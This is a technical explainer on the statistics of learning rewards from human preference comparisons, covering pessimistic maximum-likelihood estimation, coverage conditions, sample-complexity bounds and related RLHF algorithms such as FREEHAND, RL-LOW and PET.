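They then prove that the greedy policy can fail with just three actions, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Each of the n comparisons is between actions 1 and 3 with probability 1/n, and otherwise between actions 1 and 2. For n above 500, the dataset contains exactly one comparison of actions 1 and 3 with probability at least 0.36, and action 3 wins that comparison with probability at least 0.26. The greedy policy then chooses action 3 and loses a reward of 1, which happens in at least 9 percent of datasets. They see this design as imitating high-dimensional problems, where there are about as many samples as unknowns. They add that the chance of failure approaches 1 with more actions, as in the example with 20 poor responses.

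The theorem's relevance to language models depends on which of the two designs is more realistic. If developers keep relabeling a fixed set of responses, labelers eventually compare even the rare pairs many times. If each new batch of data brings new prompts and responses, labelers will always have compared some pairs only once.

### Ties, limits and early stopping

In the three-action problem, about 37 percent of datasets contain no comparison of actions 1 and 3. Every value of action 3's reward then fits equally well, and the greedy choice depends on how the software breaks ties. The 9 percent figure excludes these datasets. The four-action design avoids this problem by fixing the number of comparisons in advance.

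Limiting the size of the weights does not fix the greedy policy in the four-action example, because it changes the size of the fitted θ₁ but rarely its sign. It also makes the error in the fitted reward harder to detect in a held-out test. Without a limit, one upset drives the fitted reward gap to infinity, so the model gives probability zero to an outcome that occurs 73 percent of the time, and its expected prediction loss is infinite. With the limit, the upset adds only about 0.64/n to the expected prediction loss, which is 0.0006 for 1,000 comparisons and would be very hard to detect.

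Limits on rewards also matter for pessimistic methods. In the 2024 paper, Zhu and colleagues simulated 60 comparisons with 10 or 20 actions and no limit on the rewards, and the pessimistic estimate led to a poor policy too. They suggest that the missing limit is the reason, since their guarantee for pessimism assumes one. The evidence is weak because they used only one random seed.

Stopping the fit early can help. The same paper shows that if all rewards start equal, one gradient step makes each fitted reward proportional to the action's wins minus its losses. In the example with 20 poor responses, a dataset with two upsets gives the good response a score of 18 − 2 = 16 and each upset winner a score of 1, so the greedy policy chooses the good response. This may partly explain why developers often train reward models for only one pass over the data. Early stopping doesn't always work, however.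 In the four-action example, one gradient step on θ₁ and θ₂ from zero still leaves θ₁ positive after an upset, and the greedy policy still picks action 1 or 2.

The method that gives the paper its name extends this idea to longer training. After each pass, it replaces every label with a mixture of the old label and the model's current prediction. Labels for rarely seen pairs move toward 50% before the fitted rewards have changed much, while frequent pairs keep roughly their observed win rates.

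Zhu and colleagues tested the method on reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true rewards and sampled labels from them under the Bradley-Terry model. With ordinary maximum likelihood, prediction loss on held-out data began to rise after one or two passes, and the true reward of the trained policy fell after a few thousand steps. With smoothed labels, neither happened. Reward overoptimization can therefore occur even when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. But the experiment does not show that sampling noise causes all of it, because the smaller models may have been unable to represent the larger one's scores. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias may contribute.

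### When greedy is no worse than pessimistic

The four-action example favors pessimism because the best action is well covered relative to action 3. If the design stays the same but the first true weight changes from −1 to 1, so that θ* = (1, 0.1, −1.1), action 1 becomes the best, with a reward of 1.1. The greedy policy picks it unless action 3 wins the single comparison with action 2, which again has probability 0.27. A pessimistic learner with action 3 as its baseline always picks action 3 or 4 and gives up at least 1 in reward, because one label cannot establish that action 1 is better.

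The choice of baseline has a similar effect. With the original weights and action 2 as the baseline, the pessimistic learner has solid evidence only about action 1, so it chooses action 1 or 2 in every dataset. The greedy policy makes that mistake only about a quarter of the time. Actions 1 and 2 are also the most common in the data, so the rule of thumb that Zhu and colleagues suggest fails on their own example.

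Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) made a general version of this point for observed rewards in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They fixed the number of observations of each action and considered every possible assignment of average rewards between 0 and 1. The greedy rule, the lower-bound rule and even an optimistic rule that picks the action with the highest upper bound all have the best possible worst-case loss over these assignments, up to logarithmic factors. This loss is of order 1/√n_min, where n_min is the count of the least observed action.

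The rules do well on different problems. According to bounds from Xiao and colleagues, the lower-bound rule needs many observations of one good action. The optimistic rule needs many observations of every action worse than some good one, and the greedy rule needs many observations of that good action as well. The lower-bound rule's condition is the easiest to meet. If a random half of ten actions is well observed, the lower-bound rule has a better bound than the optimistic rule with probability at least 251/252, and Xiao and colleagues say the same argument applies to the greedy rule. The case for pessimism thus assumes that the data cover some good policy, which is plausible when competent people or a reasonably good model produced the responses.

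For linear rewards, the greedy policy succeeds when the data cover every direction in which two policies can differ. Its loss relative to any comparator is at most the data norm of the error times the linear coefficient of the difference between the two policies. If that coefficient stays below a fixed number for every pair of policies, the loss shrinks like 1/√n without pessimism. In the four-action example, dividing the comparisons evenly would be enough. If 500 of the 1,000 comparisons were between actions 2 and 3, action 2 would win a majority of them with probability below 10⁻²⁵.

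## Pessimistic estimation with linear rewards

When the reward is linear, the lower-bound rule reduces to a short formula. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic MLE uses the same fitted weights as the greedy policy, but subtracts a penalty from each policy's estimated reward in proportion to that policy's linear coverage coefficient.

The true reward is θ*·φ(s, a), where θ* is a vector of d unknown weights and φ(s, a) is a feature vector with Euclidean norm at most L. The weights sum to zero, and θ* has norm at most B, so every reward lies between −LB and LB. For a language model, φ is usually the output of the pretrained network with its last layer removed. The theory treats φ as fixed, although InstructGPT's training could also update it.

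### From fitted weights to a policy

The method has four steps.

1. Fit the weights θ̂ by maximum likelihood.
2. Compute the covariance Σ of the feature differences in the data, and add a small number λ to its diagonal to get Σ_λ. The confidence set contains every θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖_Σλ ≤ f. This is an ellipsoid around θ̂, narrow in directions where the compared responses often differ and long in directions where they rarely do.
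3. For each policy π, let m be its average feature vector minus a reference vector v. Its worst-case value is L(π) = θ̂·m − f √(mᵀ Σ_λ⁻¹ m).
4. Choose the policy with the highest L(π).

The formula in step 3 follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If θ = θ̂ + u, then u·m is at least −‖u‖_Σλ √(mᵀ Σ_λ⁻¹ m), and some u on the surface of the ellipsoid attains this bound. The learner therefore never has to search over reward functions. The set in the paper also excludes weight vectors longer than B, so the exact minimum can be higher than the formula's value, which is still a valid lower bound.

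In the sky example, with response B as the reference and λ = 0, the linear coefficient is 1.005 for A and 10.05 for C. A standard large-sample calculation gives f = 0.27 for a 95 percent ellipsoid. The worst-case values are 0.995 − 0.28 = 0.72 for A, 1.10 − 2.76 = −1.66 for C and exactly 0 for B, so the learner chooses A. It would make the same choice for any f between about 0.012 and 0.99. It would choose C, as the greedy policy does, if f were smaller, and B if f were larger.

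The penalty depends on a policy's average features over all prompts, so the learner needs to know how common each prompt is and cannot choose the response to each prompt separately. The best policy under L may also be randomized. Suppose two responses have rewards θ₁ + θ₂ and θ₁ − θ₂, and the data determine θ₁ but not θ₂. Each response has a large penalty, but an even mixture of them has reward θ₁ and almost no penalty. Subtracting a separate penalty for each prompt is simpler, but by the triangle inequality the total penalty is at least as large.

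### How large the ellipsoid must be

The method needs an f large enough that the ellipsoid contains θ*. In their Lemma 3.1, Zhu and colleagues prove that for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σλ ≤ f = c √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ), where γ = 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)).

Here c is a constant that does not depend on the problem, and the paper gives no value for it.

The proof compares the noise in the data with the curvature of the log-likelihood. At θ*, the gradient of the average log-likelihood is an average of n independent terms with mean zero. With high probability, its size in the norm defined by Σ_λ⁻¹ is at most of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n). The curvature in every direction is at least γ times the variance of the feature differences in that direction. Because θ̂ has at least as high a likelihood as θ*, the distance between them is at most about the size of this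 gradient divided by γ. The term λB² comes from adding λ to the diagonal in Σ_λ. Both weight vectors have length at most B, so this raises the squared distance by at most 4λB².

### The guarantee and its proof

Theorem 3.2 concerns the policy π̂ that the method chooses with this f. With probability at least 1 − δ, every comparator π satisfies

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2f √(mᵀ Σ_λ⁻¹ m),

where m belongs to the comparator. (The theorem as printed omits the factor 2, which appears in the proof.)

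If the ellipsoid contains θ*, as it does with probability at least 1 − δ, then L(π) is a valid lower bound on J(π) − θ*·v for every policy. The general argument for pessimism then gives

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ θ*·m − L(π) = (θ* − θ̂)·m + f √(mᵀ Σ_λ⁻¹ m).

By Cauchy–Schwarz, (θ* − θ̂)·m is at most ‖θ* − θ̂‖_Σλ √(mᵀ Σ_λ⁻¹ m), and hence at most f √(mᵀ Σ_λ⁻¹ m), which completes the proof. The proof uses maximum likelihood only to obtain the ellipsoid, so any other estimate with a valid ellipsoid would also work.

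### What each factor contributes

When λ can be zero and the comparator's linear coefficient is Λ, a suboptimality of at most ε requires about

n = 4c²Λ² (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²ε²)

comparisons. Halving ε takes four times the data, and so does doubling Λ. More confidence is cheap, since lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.001 only raises log(1/δ) from 2.3 to 6.9.

The dimension d loosens the bound more, because it counts every feature, including those irrelevant to the comparator. Suppose a reward model has 4,000 features, LB = 1 and Λ = 1, and labelers make 100,000 comparisons. Then √(d/n) is 0.2 and 1/γ is 5.1, so the bound is about 2.0c. No policy can lose more than 2 when all rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the bound is informative only if c is below 1. With ten million comparisons, the bound would be about 0.2c.

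Estimation requires λ only if Σ has no inverse and some allowed weight vectors differ in a direction that the data do not cover. Zhu and colleagues suggest λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n), which makes the two terms inside f equal. In a direction with no data, a unit of m then adds a penalty of √2·cB, which is comparable to B, the most that a unit of m can contribute to the reward.

### Near-certain comparisons

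The constant γ is a lower bound on the slope of the sigmoid over the range of possible reward gaps. The number of samples needed scales with 1/γ², which is about 26 when LB = 1 and about 22,600 when LB = 5.

The lemma's factor 1/γ² is actually larger, because two rewards between −LB and LB can differ by 2LB. The proof uses 2LB in place of LB, as does the paper's own result for rankings split into pairs. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), which applies the lemma to two reward functions at once, likewise bases the curvature on feature differences of length up to 2, twice the limit for a single feature vector. With this correction, 1/γ² is about 91 when LB = 1 and about 485 million when LB = 5.

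The correction can change the learner's choice. In the sky example, if c were 1, the lemma would give f = 0.77 with γ as stated and f = 2.3 with the corrected γ. The large-sample calculation gives 0.27. At f = 2.3, the penalty for A exceeds its estimated reward, so the learner chooses B even though A won 73 percent of 400 comparisons.

The slope matters because comparisons with near-certain outcomes give little information about the size of a reward gap. A response wins 99.3 percent of the time when its reward is 5 higher and 99.8 percent when it is 6 higher, and telling these rates apart takes many comparisons. Estimating a gap with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 16 comparisons if the gap is 0, 600 if it is 5, and 88,000 if it is 10. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this effect saturation in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*.

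A comparison with a near-certain outcome still shows which of its two responses is better, but rankings are hard to infer indirectly from such comparisons. Suppose two good responses have rewards 6 and 5, and labelers compare each of them 1,000 times with a poor response of reward 0, but never with each other. The standard error of the estimated gap between the good responses is about 0.75, which is large relative to the true gap of 1. Nine direct comparisons between them would be about as informative as these 2,000. The linear coefficient gives an effective sample size of 500, because it depends only on the features and not on how lopsided the comparisons are. The factor γ compensates for this by covering the worst case, in which every comparison is as lopsided as the reward limits allow.

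The lemma's error bound is loose because its proof combines the largest possible noise with the smallest possible curvature, although the near-certain comparisons with the least curvature also have very little noise. For large n, the paper's asymptotic formula for the MLE implies a squared error in the data norm of at most about d/(γn), compared with d/(γ²n) in the lemma. Some exponential dependence on the reward gap is still unavoidable offline. If the two good responses beat the poor one by a gap of about G, the number of comparisons needed to tell which of the two is better grows like e^G. The 1/γ factor in the tighter bound grows like e^(2LB), where 2LB is the largest possible gap, while the lemma's sample size grows like e^(4LB).

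A learner that can request new comparisons can largely avoid this exponential factor. The method of Zhang and colleagues compares the response that has the highest fitted reward with another that may be good and whose gap from the first is uncertain. Both responses tend to be good as learning proceeds, so their comparisons are close and informative. The main term in the method's total loss grows only polynomially with the size of the rewards, and the exponential factor multiplies only a term that is logarithmic in the number of rounds. Ben Yahmed (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, also avoids an unfavourable dependence on the slope and concludes that learning from comparisons is as statistically efficient as learning from observed rewards. Both results are for online learning, and an offline learner with lopsided comparisons cannot collect closer ones.

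### What no method can improve

Theorem 3.10 is the lower bound of order Λ√(d/n) for linear rewards. Zhu and colleagues prove it using d/3 equally common prompts with three responses each. Response 3 has reward 0 and response 2 has a small positive reward. The reward of response 1 is either x above or x below that of response 2, with the sign independent across prompts. Labelers compare responses 1 and 2 only with response 3, and response 1 appears in a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons.

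Each prompt therefore has about 6n/(dΛ²) comparisons that help show whether response 1 is the best. Detecting a difference of x takes on the order of 1/x² comparisons. If x is about Λ√(d/n), every method will, in expectation, choose wrongly on a constant fraction of the prompts in at least one version of the problem, so its expected loss is a constant times Λ√(d/n).

The upper bound in Theorem 3.2 depends on n, d and Λ in the same way as the lower bound, so when LB is fixed, pessimistic MLE has the best possible dependence on these three quantities, up to a constant. The lower bound does not determine the best possible dependence on γ. All rewards in the construction are so close to zero that every response wins between 45 and 55 percent of its comparisons, the range in which comparisons are most informative.

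The proof also needs a larger sample than the theorem's stated condition, which is n of at least a constant times dΛ². It requires x to be below 1/(6d), which holds only when n exceeds about 12d³Λ². A more careful count with the same construction reduces this to the order of d²Λ², which is still tens of millions of comparisons with 4,000 features and Λ = 2. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a later lower bound, in terms of coverage and dimension, for any method that learns only from comparisons of responses sampled from the reference policy.

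### Rankings of several responses

Labelers often rank K responses to a prompt instead of comparing two. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model to this case. It assumes that the labeler picks the best response with probability proportional to e^reward, then picks the best of the rest in the same way, and so on. The probability of a ranking is

∏ₖ exp(r(k-th response)) / Σ_{j ≥ k} exp(r(j-th response)).

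A developer can maximize this full likelihood, as the makers of the early language models Starling 7B and 34B did, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The developers of InstructGPT instead split each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fitted the Bradley-Terry model as if the pairs were separate comparisons. Under the Plackett-Luce model, each pair taken alone follows the Bradley-Terry model, so Zhu and colleagues could prove that both estimates converge to the true weights. Either one can serve as the centre of the ellipsoid in pessimistic MLE. (The same paper extends the analysis to demonstrations by treating each as a choice among all possible trajectories.)

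Splitting a ranking into pairs loses some information because the pairs are not independent. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, then A is necessarily above C, but splitting counts that as a third piece of evidence. The estimator based on the full likelihood therefore has smaller variance when n is large.

The loss is easy to calculate when all K responses have the same reward. A ranking of four responses yields 6 pairs but contains only as much information as 3.8 independent comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, or 3.6 after splitting. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs but is equivalent to 12.3 independent comparisons, or 10.8 after splitting. Splitting therefore requires about 6 percent more rankings when K = 4 and 14 percent more when K = 9. Taking n as the number of pairs is a larger danger for pessimistic methods. With nine responses per ranking, this would make the ellipsoid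 too small by a factor of 1.8.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the two estimates in a simulation with K = 4 and K = 9. They drew three-dimensional features and weights from normal distributions and used between 10 and 500 samples. Both estimates converged, but the full-likelihood estimate had the smaller error, by a wider margin at K = 9.

Their finite-sample bounds instead favor splitting. The bound for the full likelihood has an extra factor of K⁴ and a smaller γ, equal to e^(−4LB). With K = 9 and LB = 1, it requires about 200,000 times as many rankings as the bound for splitting, if the unspecified constants are equal. They attribute this to a loose analysis and consider only small K, citing a recommendation that people rank no more than seven options at once.

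Neither bound shows a benefit from longer rankings. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) reports that Lee, Yi and Oh have since proved such a benefit under the Plackett-Luce model, if the analysis uses suitably informative observations. They also found that splitting can be faster to compute and perform better in practice on the same rankings. The efficiency advantage of the full likelihood is a large-sample result that assumes the Plackett-Luce model is correct, and it is modest for short rankings.

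### When the error falls exponentially

The bounds so far shrink like 1/√n because they cover the worst problem at each sample size. On a fixed problem, the error can fall much faster. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen and Tan, 2026) proves this for RL-LOW (reinforcement learning with locally optimal weights), a greedy method that uses no pessimism.

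RL-LOW computes the win rate for every pair that labelers compared. It clips extreme rates to the range allowed by the known bound on rewards, and converts each rate p into the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), which estimates the pair's reward gap. To estimate the gap between any two responses to a prompt, it writes their feature difference as a weighted sum of the compared pairs' feature differences, and takes the same weighted sum of those pairs' log-odds. Many sets of weights are usually possible, and RL-LOW uses the set that minimizes a measure of the estimate's variance. For each prompt, it chooses the response with the highest estimated reward.

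The guarantee depends on a hardness parameter,

H = max over prompts and inferior responses of (squared linear coefficient) / (reward gap)²,

where both quantities are relative to the best response to the same prompt. Chen and Tan prove that for sufficiently large n the expected loss of RL-LOW is at most exp(−n/(c₁H)). They also prove a matching lower bound for problems in which one response is at least four times as hard to rule out as any other. For each such problem there is a second one, with the same features and comparisons but different weights, whose hardness is between H and 8H. The expected losses of any method on the two problems add up to at least exp(−n/(c₂H)) for large n. No method can therefore have an exponent that depends on H in a fundamentally better way.

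In the sky example, C is the harder response to rule out, with a squared coefficient of 102 and a gap of 2, so H = 25.5. With the original 404 comparisons, RL-LOW chooses C about 6 percent of the time. If the dataset grows in the same proportions, the chance of choosing C falls to about 1 in 100,000 with 2,020 comparisons and about 1 in a billion with 4,040.

The exponential bound does not contradict the lower bound of Λ√(d/n). In the lower bound's construction, the reward gap shrinks as n grows, so H grows in proportion to n and the exponential bound never becomes small. Chen and Tan keep the gaps fixed and assume that each prompt has a unique best response. They also keep each pair's share of the data fixed, which excludes designs like the four-action example, where the decisive comparison occurs only once however large the dataset is.

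Their coverage condition is stronger than the one for pessimistic MLE. Every feature difference between two responses to the same prompt must be a linear combination of the feature differences between responses compared in the data. In effect, the data must cover all policies, although some coefficients may be large. They prove that if the condition fails, there are weights for which no method's loss goes to zero. Theorem 3.2 still gives a useful guarantee in that case, relative to any comparator that the data cover.

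The requirement that n be sufficiently large also matters. In the earlier example with 20 poor responses, n/H is 4.8, and with c₁ = 1 the bound would be below 0.01, but the greedy policy chooses a poor response in 88 percent of datasets. With 44 poor responses, n/H is still 4.8, and the failure rate is 99 percent. H depends only on the hardest response, not on the number of responses, so with more responses the bound holds only at a larger n. RL-LOW also has a guarantee of order 1/√n that holds for every n, but it contains a sum over all inferior responses, which is enormous for a language model. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the limit on rewards, so near-certain comparisons still weaken these results.

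Chen and Tan explain that they did not adapt pessimistic MLE because its guarantee can fail with probability δ. An exponentially small expected loss would therefore require δ to shrink like exp(−n/H), and the learner does not know H. With a fixed δ, pessimistic MLE can still find the optimal policy on a fixed, well-covered problem with finitely many prompts and responses. Once the bound in Theorem 3.2 falls below the smallest loss that any wrong choice could cause, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy makes no wrong choices.

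## Pessimism with general reward classes

Reward models in practice are usually neural networks, and training can adjust every layer, so the linear theory's fixed feature vector and ellipsoid of plausible weights no longer apply. A network's output is not linear in its weights, and very different weights can produce the same rewards, so distance from the fitted weights is a poor measure of which reward functions remain plausible. Zhan and colleagues instead judge a reward function's plausibility by its likelihood. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, accepts any class of reward functions and has three steps.

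1. Find the MLE r̂ in the class.
2. Keep every function in the class whose log-likelihood is within a slack ζ of r̂'s. These functions form the confidence set.
3. Choose the policy with the highest worst-case value L(π) over this set, measured against a known baseline μ.

In the sky example, fixing B's reward at 0 leaves two unknown rewards, so the standard large-sample slack for a 95 percent set is ζ = 3.0. The lowest reward the likelihood set allows for A is 0.72, the same as with the ellipsoid. For C, which won three of its four comparisons, the likelihood set runs from −1.47 to 5.2 and the ellipsoid from −1.66 to 3.86. The likelihood set is lopsided because three wins in four are stronger evidence against a very low reward than against a very high one.

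### How much slack the set needs

The true reward r* is rarely the MLE, so the slack must be large enough to keep r* in the set. Suppose first that the class has M functions. For any fixed function r, consider the probability of the observed choices under r divided by their probability under r*. This ratio averages 1 over datasets generated by r*, because the probabilities that r assigns to the possible outcomes sum to 1. By Markov's inequality, the ratio exceeds M/δ with probability at most δ/M. By a union bound, the probability that the ratio exceeds M/δ for any of the M functions is at most δ, so a slack of log(M/δ) keeps r* in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million functions and δ = 0.05, the slack is 16.8.

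Most reward classes are infinite, so Zhan and colleagues count brackets instead of functions. A bracket is a pair of functions that bound a reward function's predicted choice probabilities from below and above on every possible comparison. Its width is the distance between the two functions, summed over both outcomes. The bracketing number 𝒩(ε) is the smallest number of brackets of width at most ε needed to cover every reward function in the class.

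If the only unknown is a reward gap between −1 and 1, the win rate lies between 0.27 and 0.73. With n = 1,000 comparisons, the proof uses ε = 1/1,000, and 925 brackets are enough. This infinite class therefore counts as roughly 925 functions, and the logarithm of that number is 6.8. With a million comparisons, the logarithm rises only to 13.7. The two outcome probabilities given by a bracket's upper function can sum to slightly more than 1, but the average likelihood ratio stays below (1 + 1/n)ⁿ, which is less than e.

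For linear rewards with d features, feature vectors of length at most L and weights of length at most B, Zhan and colleagues prove that log 𝒩(1/n) is at most of order d log(LBn). A neural network with p 16-bit weights can represent at most 2^(16p) functions, a crude count whose logarithm is about 11p. For a network with 7 billion weights, this logarithm is about 78 billion, far more than the number of comparisons in any dataset. The theory covers such a network in principle, but its bound is informative only if the functions the network can represent are much less varied than this count allows.

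### The guarantee

Theorem 1 makes three assumptions. People's choices follow a known increasing function Φ of the reward gap (the sigmoid, in the Bradley-Terry model). The class contains r*. Every function in the class takes values between 0 and r_max. If ζ is a suitable constant times log(𝒩(1/n)/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ C(π) κ √( c log(𝒩(1/n)/δ) / n ).

C(π) is the reward-class coverage coefficient of the comparator, c is an unspecified constant, and κ depends on the slope of Φ. The first of the proof's three steps shows that r* belongs to the confidence set.

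The next step shows that every function in the set predicts people's choices well. Let q be the root-mean-square difference between the win rates that r predicts and the true ones, over the distribution of compared pairs. Each new comparison tends to make r less likely relative to r*. For a class of M functions, a standard calculation shows that with high probability the log-likelihood of r falls short of that of r* by at least

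nq² − 2 log(2M/δ).

With a slack of log(2M/δ), every function in the set falls short by at most the slack, so q² is at most 3 log(2M/δ)/n. With a million functions, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 comparisons, q is at most 0.072, so every function in the set predicts win rates to within about 7 percentage points on a typical comparison.

The last step converts the error in win rates into a bound on suboptimality. If win rates are off by q, reward gaps are off by at most κq. The error in the comparator's advantage over the baseline can be larger than this by a factor of at most the coverage coefficient C(π), so no function in the set underestimates that advantage by more than C(π)κq. By the general argument for pessimism, the suboptimality is also at most C(π)κq.

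If r_max = 1 and C(π) = 1, the bound in the numerical example is 0.37. It falls to 0.12 with 100,000 comparisons. With the original number of comparisons, making the class a million times larger, for a total of a trillion functions, raises the bound only from 0.37 to 0.49. A larger class makes realizability more plausible, but it can also raise C(π), which would increase the bound further.

### The link constant

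The constant κ is one divided by the smallest slope of Φ between −r_max and r_max. For the sigmoid,

κ = 2 + e^(r_max) + e^(−r_max),

which is 5.1 for r_max = 1 and about 22,000 for r_max = 10. It has the same form as 1/γ in the linear theory, with r_max in place of LB.

κ grows exponentially with r_max because the sigmoid is flat at its ends. If the probability of choosing an option instead rose linearly from 0 to 1 as the gap went from −r_max to r_max, κ would be 2r_max, or 20 for r_max = 10. But Φ has to describe how people actually choose, so the analyst can't pick a curve just because it gives a smaller κ.

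### No worse than the source of the data

The bound in Theorem 1 is zero when the comparator is the baseline, so FREEHAND's policy is, with high probability, at least as good as the baseline. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend using the policy that generated one side of each pair as the baseline. The learner needs the baseline's average reward under each candidate function. It can estimate this from the responses in the dataset, which adds an error of order 1/√n.

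The guarantee is a floor and promises no improvement. With very few comparisons, the best worst-case policy may simply copy the baseline.

A better baseline raises the minimum reward that the learned policy is guaranteed. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, suggest using the responses that labelers preferred as the baseline. Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often, with rewards 1 and 0, and labelers compare pairs of independent samples from it. The policy's average reward is 0.5, but the preferred responses average 0.62.

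### What generality costs in the linear case

For linear rewards, Theorem 1 matches the guarantee of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors. Their bound grows like √d, while the bound in Theorem 1 grows like √(d log(LBn)). With LB = 1 and 100,000 comparisons, the extra factor is about 3.4 if the constants are equal. FREEHAND's coverage coefficient may be smaller than the linear one, which can offset part of this factor.

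The greater loss is computational. The ellipsoid gives each policy's worst-case value as a formula, and the likelihood set of a general class doesn't.

### When the transitions are unknown

So far we have assumed that the learner knows how actions change the state. This is true for a language model writing a single response, where the next state is the text so far plus the new word, but not for a robot or for a tutor who can't predict a student's reply. FREEHAND-transition, a second algorithm from Zhan and colleagues, also fits a transition model for each step by maximum likelihood and keeps every model whose likelihood is within a margin of the highest. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case over rewards and transitions together.

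Theorem 4 adds a second term to the bound:

H r_max C_P(π) √( c log(H 𝒩_P/δ) / n ).

Here 𝒩_P is the largest bracketing number of any step's transition class. C_P(π) measures how much larger a candidate transition model's errors can be on the states and actions the comparator visits than on those in the data. It is at most the largest ratio, at any single step, of how often the comparator visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data.

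The factor H comes from replacing the true transition model with the estimated one a step at a time. Each of the H replacements changes the policy's expected reward by at most r_max times the error at that step. The term has no κ because the learner observes the next state directly in the data. Although the reward may depend on the whole trajectory, the learner only has to model transitions one step at a time.

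Unknown transitions also weaken the guarantee that the learned policy is no worse than the baseline that produced the data. The baseline's value comes from recorded trajectories, but the learner evaluates every policy it considers under the worst plausible transition model. The second term therefore remains even when the comparator is the baseline, and the learned policy may be worse than the baseline by that amount.

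The idea of minimizing over a set of transition models comes from *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, which studies observed rewards. One version of the paper's CPPO algorithm keeps the models whose predicted probabilities are close to those of the MLE. FREEHAND-transition instead compares likelihoods, which are easier to compute because the fitting procedure already produces them.

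### Why the search is hard

FREEHAND's third step is to find the policy with the best worst case, which Zhan and colleagues acknowledge is computationally hard in general. To evaluate a single policy, the learner must find the least favourable network among those that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. This is a constrained, non-convex problem, and the learner must solve it again for every policy it considers. If the transitions are unknown, each evaluation also includes a search over transition models. Theorems 1 and 4 assume exact solutions to all these problems.

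Some methods assume linear rewards instead. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) starts from the same worst-case objective and obtains a closed form by assuming that the reward is linear in the output of a fixed encoder. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an error of order 1/√n for VPO, which avoids explicit confidence sets, but that guarantee also assumes linear function approximation.

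For observed rewards, *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* gives an algorithm that avoids the worst-case search by repeatedly drawing a transition model from a Bayesian posterior and improving the policy slightly under that model. The guarantee holds only on average over the prior, so it does not ensure good performance on any particular problem.

### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

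Zhan and colleagues suggest a Lagrangian form, which replaces the limit on the likelihood with a penalty of weight w:

max over π, min over r, of J(π; r) − J(μ; r) − w Σ log P_r(observed choice).

The sum is over the n comparisons. Gradient steps can then alternate between a policy network and a reward network. The policy network is trained to increase its own reward. The reward network is trained to lower the rewards of the policy's responses, raise those of the baseline's responses, and still fit the comparisons. Zhan and colleagues give no sample complexity for this version.

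The bound on likelihoods shows what survives if the learner solves the penalized problem exactly. Assume known transitions and a class of M functions, and let ℓ = log(M/δ). A function whose typical error on the data's reward gaps is e can undervalue the comparator by at most C(π)e, but it also incurs an extra penalty of at least w(ne²/κ² − 2ℓ). The worst choice of e then gives

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ C(π)²κ²/(4wn) + 2wℓ.

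The best weight is C(π)κ/√(8nℓ), which makes the bound C(π)κ√(2ℓ/n), the same order as FREEHAND's. But this weight depends on the comparator's coverage, which the learner usually doesn't know. If the learner sets the weight as if C(π) were 1, the factor C(π) in the bound becomes (C(π)² + 1)/2, which is 8.5 instead of 4 when C(π) = 4.

Liu and colleagues proved a theorem of the same form for prompts with single responses. Its weight doesn't depend on coverage, and its error is of order (C(π)² + 1)/√n. The theorem has a factor of (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest reward, in place of FREEHAND's κ, which makes it looser by a factor of e^R. Their objective includes a small penalty for KL divergence from the reference policy, so the bound also includes the comparator's KL divergence divided by √n.

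The weight must change with n. Suppose labelers compare only two responses, a good one with reward 1 and a baseline with reward 0, and the learner gives the average negative log-likelihood a fixed weight of 1, so w = 1/n. If a policy gives the good response with probability p, the least favourable reward gap x satisfies sigmoid(x) = 0.73 − p. Increasing p improves the worst case only until this gap reaches zero, at p = 0.23, so even with unlimited data the learner gives the good response only 23 percent of the time. Any weight above 4.3 on the average would fix this example, and a weight that grows like √n is enough in general. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, likewise warn that a likelihood penalty without its multiplier does not guarantee a good policy.

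### Methods that developers can run

The penalized problem still cannot be solved exactly for most networks, because each candidate policy has its own least favourable reward. Liu and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the order of maximization and minimization can be reversed. The learner first finds the reward function for which the best achievable penalized value is lowest, then optimizes the policy against that single function. The resulting policy also solves the original max-min problem.

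The reversal needs a compact reward class with a property close to convexity. For any two functions in the class and any mixture of their objective values, some third function in the class must have a value at least as low as the mixture under every policy. Linear classes with bounded weights satisfy this. The functions that a network of fixed size can represent generally don't form a convex set, so in the usual applications the theorem is more a motivation than a guarantee. The KL penalty makes the best policy for a given reward unique. It also gives that policy a closed form, which leads to the single-loss objectives used for language models.

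In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) drop the KL penalty and restrict the policies instead. Their method, PET, uses only policies that draw a fixed number of responses from a base model and return the one with the highest reward under some function in the class. The best such policy for a given reward function ranks responses by that same function, so the inner maximization takes no training and the learner trains only the reward model. At each step, the learner samples responses, selects the one with the highest reward, and lowers its reward relative to a reference response while still fitting the comparisons.

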